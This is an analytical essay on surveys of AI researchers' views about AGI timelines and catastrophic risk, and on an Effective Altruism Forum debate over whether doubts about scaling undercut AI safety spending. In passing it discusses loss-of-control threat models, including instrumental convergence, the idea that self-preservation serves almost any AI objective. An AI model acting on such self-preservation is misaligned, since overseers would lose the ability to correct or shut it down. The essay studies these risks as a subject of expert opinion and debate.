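A 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite asked about AI risk without requiring them to name a probability or assume that AGI would exist. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

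Grace claims only that her survey disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't justify treating 5% as an estimate of the risk. AI Impacts itself says the forecasts are probably not very reliable.

### Opinions instead of forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues reject AI Impacts' approach to surveying researchers. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, and cite the AAAI's as an example.

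The AAAI survey is an odd example, because the first result they quote from it is a forecast: 76% said that scaling is "unlikely" to produce AGI, though without giving a number or a date. Their own question about whether AGI is inevitable also asks for a forecast. The AAAI's respondents gave opinions on many other matters, such as ethics and funding, so the description fits much of the survey but not its most famous figure.

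Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The best part of the survey is its open question about people's biggest worry, which avoids suggesting answers to them. Only 3% named existential risk. But the paper's conclusion goes too far, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here, and would then not be among the 3%.

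The way the team sorted the answers also makes the concern look smaller, because alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and general safety each had a separate category. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use. But the misuse categories, combined in the same way, come to nearly 25%. So researchers do seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about what AI will do by itself, but by a smaller margin than the 3% for existential risk alone suggests.

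Bao and colleagues grouped people by how they perceived both the risks and the benefits of AI. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 9.5% of scientists were sceptical of AI, compared with 25.3% of the public. The scientists who saw high risks and high benefits would be hard to classify as optimists or pessimists, which is a good reason not to treat the AAAI's percentages as support for either side.

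### Do people who aren't worried know the arguments?

Field tested whether researchers knew the ideas behind the concern. One of these ideas was instrumental convergence, the usual name for Conitzer and Russell's point that self-preservation helps with almost any objective.

Field reports in his abstract that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little. So most respondents didn't know the idea, but more than 21% had heard the term.

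Respondents who were less familiar with the term were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about the danger. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute their concern to ignorance of how the systems work.

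Field's recruitment method probably strengthened the correlation. Most of his safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety. People often apply to it because they are concerned about the risks, and they learn these terms there. For example, only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. The first group had about 26 members, of whom about four agreed. The seven safety researchers' average score means that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were in the first group, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%, which is still well below 41%.

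Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether learning the arguments changes people's minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. But each person read only one short passage, and only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

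The most reassuring result for safety researchers in Field's survey is that 78% of participants agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Even someone who thinks the danger is small could easily agree with this. In the same survey, 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements.

### Priorities, regulation and a halt

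Misinformation was the top concern in both the AAAI's survey and Grace and colleagues' survey, where 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also asked about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly, which ranked seventh of 11 by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned. So loss of control might have ranked below misinformation and privacy in the AAAI's survey even if it had been on the list.

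Conitzer and Russell's case for taking that danger seriously also has some support. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's version of the King Midas problem, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, in which both experts and the public wanted more regulation. About 61% of the AAAI's respondents supported regulation.

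The AAAI survey's finding that 70% opposed a halt also fits the answers from 2023. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 30% chose "somewhat slower" and 39% wanted progress to be faster. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That figure combines slowing with stopping, so it doesn't contradict the AAAI's result.

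### What the AAAI did not report

The AAAI's published results include no estimates of when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. Even rough estimates would have made the other results easier to interpret, although they would have been unreliable and omitting them spared the society most of Dietterich's objections. A respondent who thought AGI was a century away and one who expected it by 2035 through a new method could both have called scaling unlikely to work, though they would want very different things from a government. The 77% who prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI could include both people who put the chance of extinction at 10% and people who put it at zero.

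## How did AI safety researchers respond?

Russell, Conitzer and Bengio, all known for their concern about advanced AI, helped write the AAAI report. Safety researchers outside the panel seem to have mostly ignored it. The fullest debate was on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one writer used the 76% figure to argue that the forum's members were far too worried about AGI arriving soon.

### Inside the panel

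Russell doubted scaling and worried about AGI well before the report came out. In a July 2024 talk to fellow safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he said that LLMs may be a detour on the way to AGI and that "scaling them up is not the answer". He disagreed with his co-author Norvig, who thinks researchers already have the basic template for AGI, much as the Wright brothers had one for the aeroplane. Russell thinks many basic concepts are still missing.

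He then put that question aside and turned to what happens if researchers succeed. He said people have to plan for AI that exceeds human abilities, and that though they may disagree about the timing, "almost no one thinks that this is impossible". So he could doubt scaling and still consider loss of control an urgent problem.

His objection to scaling is also partly about safety. He told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling seemed misplaced and were "unaccompanied by any comparable efforts to understand what was going on" (quoted in TechSpot). The complaint about understanding would apply even more strongly if scaling worked.

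On 16 June 2025, Russell, Horvitz and Hoos discussed AGI in an hour-long public webinar moderated by Rossi. UMBC's event notice, *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025), advertised "balanced perspectives" on AGI's potential and the "serious considerations" it raises. AIhub published the video on 12 December, without a transcript or summary. No outlet seems to have reported what the three speakers said about AGI or its risks. They may have disagreed, since Russell had signed the 2023 call for a pause and Horvitz had opposed one.

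### Outside the panel

Teun van der Weij, an AI safety researcher, posted the 76% figure on LessWrong, a forum where many people in his field write, saying he hadn't seen the report posted anywhere. No safety organisation appears to have published a response to the report. There is also no obvious discussion of it in the field's newsletters or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment work, though one of them may well have mentioned it in passing.

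Safety researchers may have said little about the report because it contained little that was new to them. They had argued for years about whether LLMs would lead to AGI, and a survey that gave neither dates nor reasons could add little to that argument. Conitzer and Russell's chapter also made the case for loss-of-control risk more briefly than Russell had elsewhere. Still, safety researchers did little to explain a figure that other people were using to dismiss their concerns.

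### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Yarrow Bouchard, a frequent critic of the movement's views on AI, predicted in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (5 December 2025) that an investment bubble in AI would burst sooner or later. Bouchard hoped this would make effective altruists reconsider their belief that AGI was near.

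Bouchard cited the 76% along with other signs that scaling was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had declared the age of scaling over. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, had estimated that scaling up reinforcement learning alone would take a million times the total computing power used in training to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. For Grok 4, a model that xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five new data centres and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

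This is a serious objection to one kind of scaling, but Ord still worries about AI. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. Bouchard thought it hard to deny that people would eventually build AGI if science kept advancing, but said of the timing, "It's not even close to the moment."

The commenter Mjreard agreed that people in the movement expected AGI too soon and would lose some credibility as a result. But Mjreard argued that even if 76% of experts call success "unlikely", most could still put the chance at 10% or more. That would be "more than enough" to justify the movement's work on AI, which by Mjreard's account involved only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year.

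Another commenter, David Mathers, wrote that people attach very different percentages to "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so a figure above 10% was "not all that obvious". He still took the answers as evidence that respondents didn't find the idea "totally stupid", and he thought even a fairly low probability of AGI soon was well worth worrying about. A commenter called Jason noted that the survey is compatible with a majority of respondents putting the probability at 10% or more, but doesn't show that they did.

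Some organisations reduce this problem by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "unlikely" for a chance of 0–33% and "very unlikely" for 0–10%. Even under those definitions, a respondent who ticked "unlikely" could have meant 30% or 3%, and the AAAI's published results don't mention any definitions.

Bouchard had already made a similar concession about the term "AGI". In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised a survey question that asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the discussion that followed, Bouchard came to question the AAAI's result as well, because respondents might have meant different things by "AGI". Three weeks later, Bouchard again cited the 76% figure to argue against near-term AGI. When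 challenged, Bouchard quoted the survey question and acknowledged having often shortened it to a claim about LLMs, although it covers all current approaches.

### What average could the answers imply?

An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers behind the words. The AAAI hasn't published how the 76% divides between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so suppose that it divides evenly. Suppose also that the 38% who chose "unlikely" meant a 15% chance, that the 38% who chose "very unlikely" meant 4%, and that the remaining 24% meant 60%. The average is then

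0.38 × 15% + 0.38 × 4% + 0.24 × 60% = 21.6%

or about 22%. Two-thirds of this comes from the 24% who didn't express doubt, and their view is the least certain part of the example. Some of them may have been undecided. Mjreard assumed that the questionnaire had a "not sure" option, but the AAAI hasn't published the list of answers.

Other assumptions are just as consistent with the published result:

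| Assumption | "Unlikely" (38%) | "Very unlikely" (38%) | Everyone else (24%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 4% | 60% | 22% |
| The others are mostly undecided | 15% | 4% | 30% | 14% |
| The doubters are more certain | 5% | 0.5% | 60% | 16% |
| Both of these changes | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 9% |
| The doubters are less certain | 35% | 10% | 60% | 32% |

An average can also hide what most people think. Mjreard suggested that a majority might put the chance at 10% or more. In the original example 62% of respondents do, but if "unlikely" means 5%, only 24% do, even when the average is 16%. If "unlikely" means more than 10% and the other 24% are all above the threshold, a majority requires just over a third of the doubters to have chosen "unlikely", the milder answer. That seems quite likely, but the AAAI would have to publish how the doubters split to confirm it.

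The larger problem is that people on the forum were arguing about the next decade or so, but the published question has no deadline. If half of the 22% falls within ten years, the figure for the decade is 11%, which barely passes Mjreard's test. If a tenth does, it is about 2%.

Bouchard's estimate was far lower than any of these. In the same discussion, Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05%, and in February 2026 at much less than 0.01%. The survey can't support that much confidence. Even if every doubter meant exactly zero and the others meant only 10%, the average would be 2.4%, which is 48 times 0.05%. That average would be consistent with Bouchard's estimate only if nearly all of the probability lay more than ten years away.

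Bouchard relied less on the percentage than on the research challenges that the panel lists on pages 64 and 65 of the report, and on how long researchers have struggled with such problems. Bouchard argued that people who haven't looked into these problems easily come to think that AGI is closer than it is. That is a better argument than the 76%, because other people can examine each problem and check whether researchers have made progress on it.

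### Another route to AGI

Conitzer and Russell's argument about losing control doesn't depend on how researchers reach AGI, so doubt about scaling lowers the risk only as far as it lowers the chance of building AGI at all:

chance of AGI = chance that scaling works + (chance that it doesn't × chance that another method does)

Suppose that over some period scaling has a 22% chance of working, and that if it fails, another method has a 30% chance. The total chance that one of them works is then about 45%. Someone who cuts the chance for scaling to 5% still gets a total of about 34%. To bring the total below 10%, they would also have to doubt the other methods. Giving those a 3% chance, for example, makes the total about 8%. The 76% provides no evidence about the chance that other methods work.

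Bouchard (2025) argued in an October forum post, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, that some new approach will eventually generalise better than LLMs. But nobody knows what that approach is, Bouchard wrote, and it is "extremely unlikely" to get from first conception to working AGI within seven years.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, challenged this in the comments. He doesn't think LLMs will become AGI, but he used them as an example of how quickly an obscure method can advance. He asked readers to imagine hearing in 2018, when the best systems couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds, that a method known from a paper or two would within seven years attract hundreds of billions of dollars and reach the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but LLMs fulfilled it. He thought roughly even odds were a reasonable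 starting estimate for a method going from obscure papers to AGI in seven years, and added that a new method could now develop faster because researchers have far more computing power and better software.

Bouchard answered that the example worked against Byrnes's case that seven years is enough, because seven years of work on LLMs had produced a lot of progress but not AGI. Another commenter, titotal, objected that much of today's software suits the current methods and might not help with a different one. Byrnes accepted that only some of it would carry over, but pointed out that tools built for cloud computing had later helped people develop deep learning.

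Byrnes's even odds are too generous for the evidence he gives. He chose the most successful method of the period, and many others that looked promising in 2018 have been far less successful. But he didn't need even odds to make his point, because Bouchard had called the seven-year path extremely unlikely without giving a reason, which Bouchard conceded was "a reasonable complaint". One striking case makes such a low probability hard to defend without further argument.

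The two routes may also be connected, because LLMs could help researchers find the method that replaces LLMs. If so, anyone who now thinks scaled-up LLMs are more likely to do useful research should also think other methods are more likely to succeed.

Concern about AI in the movement also came before the belief that scaling would soon produce AGI. Mathers recalled in a comment on Bouchard's December post that people in Oxford were discussing AI as a possible top priority by 2014. The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder, wrote in 2022 that AGI might be more than 50 years away, and cited an estimate that it had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. People who supported safety work on those odds would have had little reason to stop when most respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

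Aïda Lahlou, a commenter who had sympathised with Bouchard in December, wrote in February 2026 that she had changed her mind about scaling. One reason was the jump from 5% to 87.5% that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. She still thought AGI unlikely within a decade, but she worried that existing AI was making cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper and that the world wasn't prepared.

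### Is it too early to prepare?

Byrnes believes that even a small chance of AGI soon justifies planning for it. In a comment on Bouchard's October post, he said that his own median guess was somewhat later than 2032, but that a 10% chance of a disaster, or even 1%, can be a good reason to work on preventing it. Nobody can be sure that terrorists are trying to get a nuclear weapon now, but governments are still right to guard against it. He compared waiting for certainty to leaving a space heater beside the curtains because there's "no guarantee that it will burn your house down".

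The philosopher Richard Chappell wrote in December that the useful question is whether the chance of AGI soon is large enough to warrant precautions. If an AI bubble burst, he argued, that wouldn't show that it had been unreasonable to answer yes. Similarly, an election forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the candidate wins.

Bouchard agreed that people shouldn't plan only for the most likely future. The disagreement was partly about the probability, since a precaution that makes sense at 10% may be a waste of money at 0.05%. Bouchard said that the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb puts the chance that alien probes have entered the solar system and threaten civilisation at 30–40%. Few people would build defences because of that estimate. Mjreard thought the comparison unfair, because physicists understand space travel well enough to consider an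 invasion very improbable, whereas nobody knows where the limits of AI progress are.

Bouchard's better objection was that preparing for AGI may be premature even if the danger is real. If AGI needs science that nobody has discovered, people can't know what kind of system to prepare for, and there are too many possibilities to cover. Bouchard borrowed the physicist David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of a future discovery amounts to making it. Bouchard argued that it would be better to wait, because each dollar spent on preparation will achieve much more as researchers learn how to build AGI.

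This argument is stronger against some projects than others. A method for reading the goals of one kind of neural network may be useless for a system built differently. But a government that can inspect large computing centres, or a laboratory that can keep its models from being stolen, would be better prepared for many kinds of AGI. The case for waiting also depends on having enough time between learning how AGI works and needing to control it. Byrnes expects very little warning, with only obscure papers to see until superhuman AI is imminent. If he is right, money saved for that period might come too late to help. Bouchard could reply that the lack of warning is also a guess about unknown science.

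Mjreard answered that most safety work consists of measuring what current models can do, studying how they work internally, testing them for bad behaviour, and researching controls on computing hardware, so it isn't about unknown systems. That describes a practical field well, but it fits awkwardly with the argument that AGI might come by another route. The less AGI resembles an LLM, the less researchers can learn about it by studying LLMs. People who doubt scaling can therefore consistently worry about AGI, but they have reason to want to shift research towards problems that any capable system would raise. Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI is an example, although it would lose much of its value if AGI turned out to be nothing like a brain.

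Spending on AI safety can also leave less for other work. A commenter called Arepo argued that a 10% chance of AGI this decade wouldn't by itself justify the movement's spending on AI. The case for that spending also depends on how likely AGI is later, how likely other catastrophes are, and how bad they would be. Arepo thought it reasonable to put the chance of other catastrophes at 1–2% a year, and to think that the expected long-term harm from a collapse of civilisation could be nearly half that from extinction.

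On those figures, such a catastrophe has a 10–18% chance of happening over ten years, which is about as bad as a 5–9% chance of extinction. A 10% chance of AGI would match that 5% only if AGI, once built, had about a 50% chance of causing extinction. Donors would also need to know how much their money could reduce each danger, which neither Arepo nor Mjreard estimated.

The trade-off had already begun to affect organisations. Another commenter, Denkenberger, reported that two groups working on other global catastrophes had shrunk and that several more had switched almost entirely to AI. One of the two was ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. Denkenberger acknowledged that his association with ALLFED biased him.

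Jason raised a different concern, that AI safety itself could suffer. Safety advocates increasingly need support from politicians and the public. If outsiders come to associate their cause with the claim that AGI is imminent, a crash could discredit the whole subject, including arguments that never depended on scaling.
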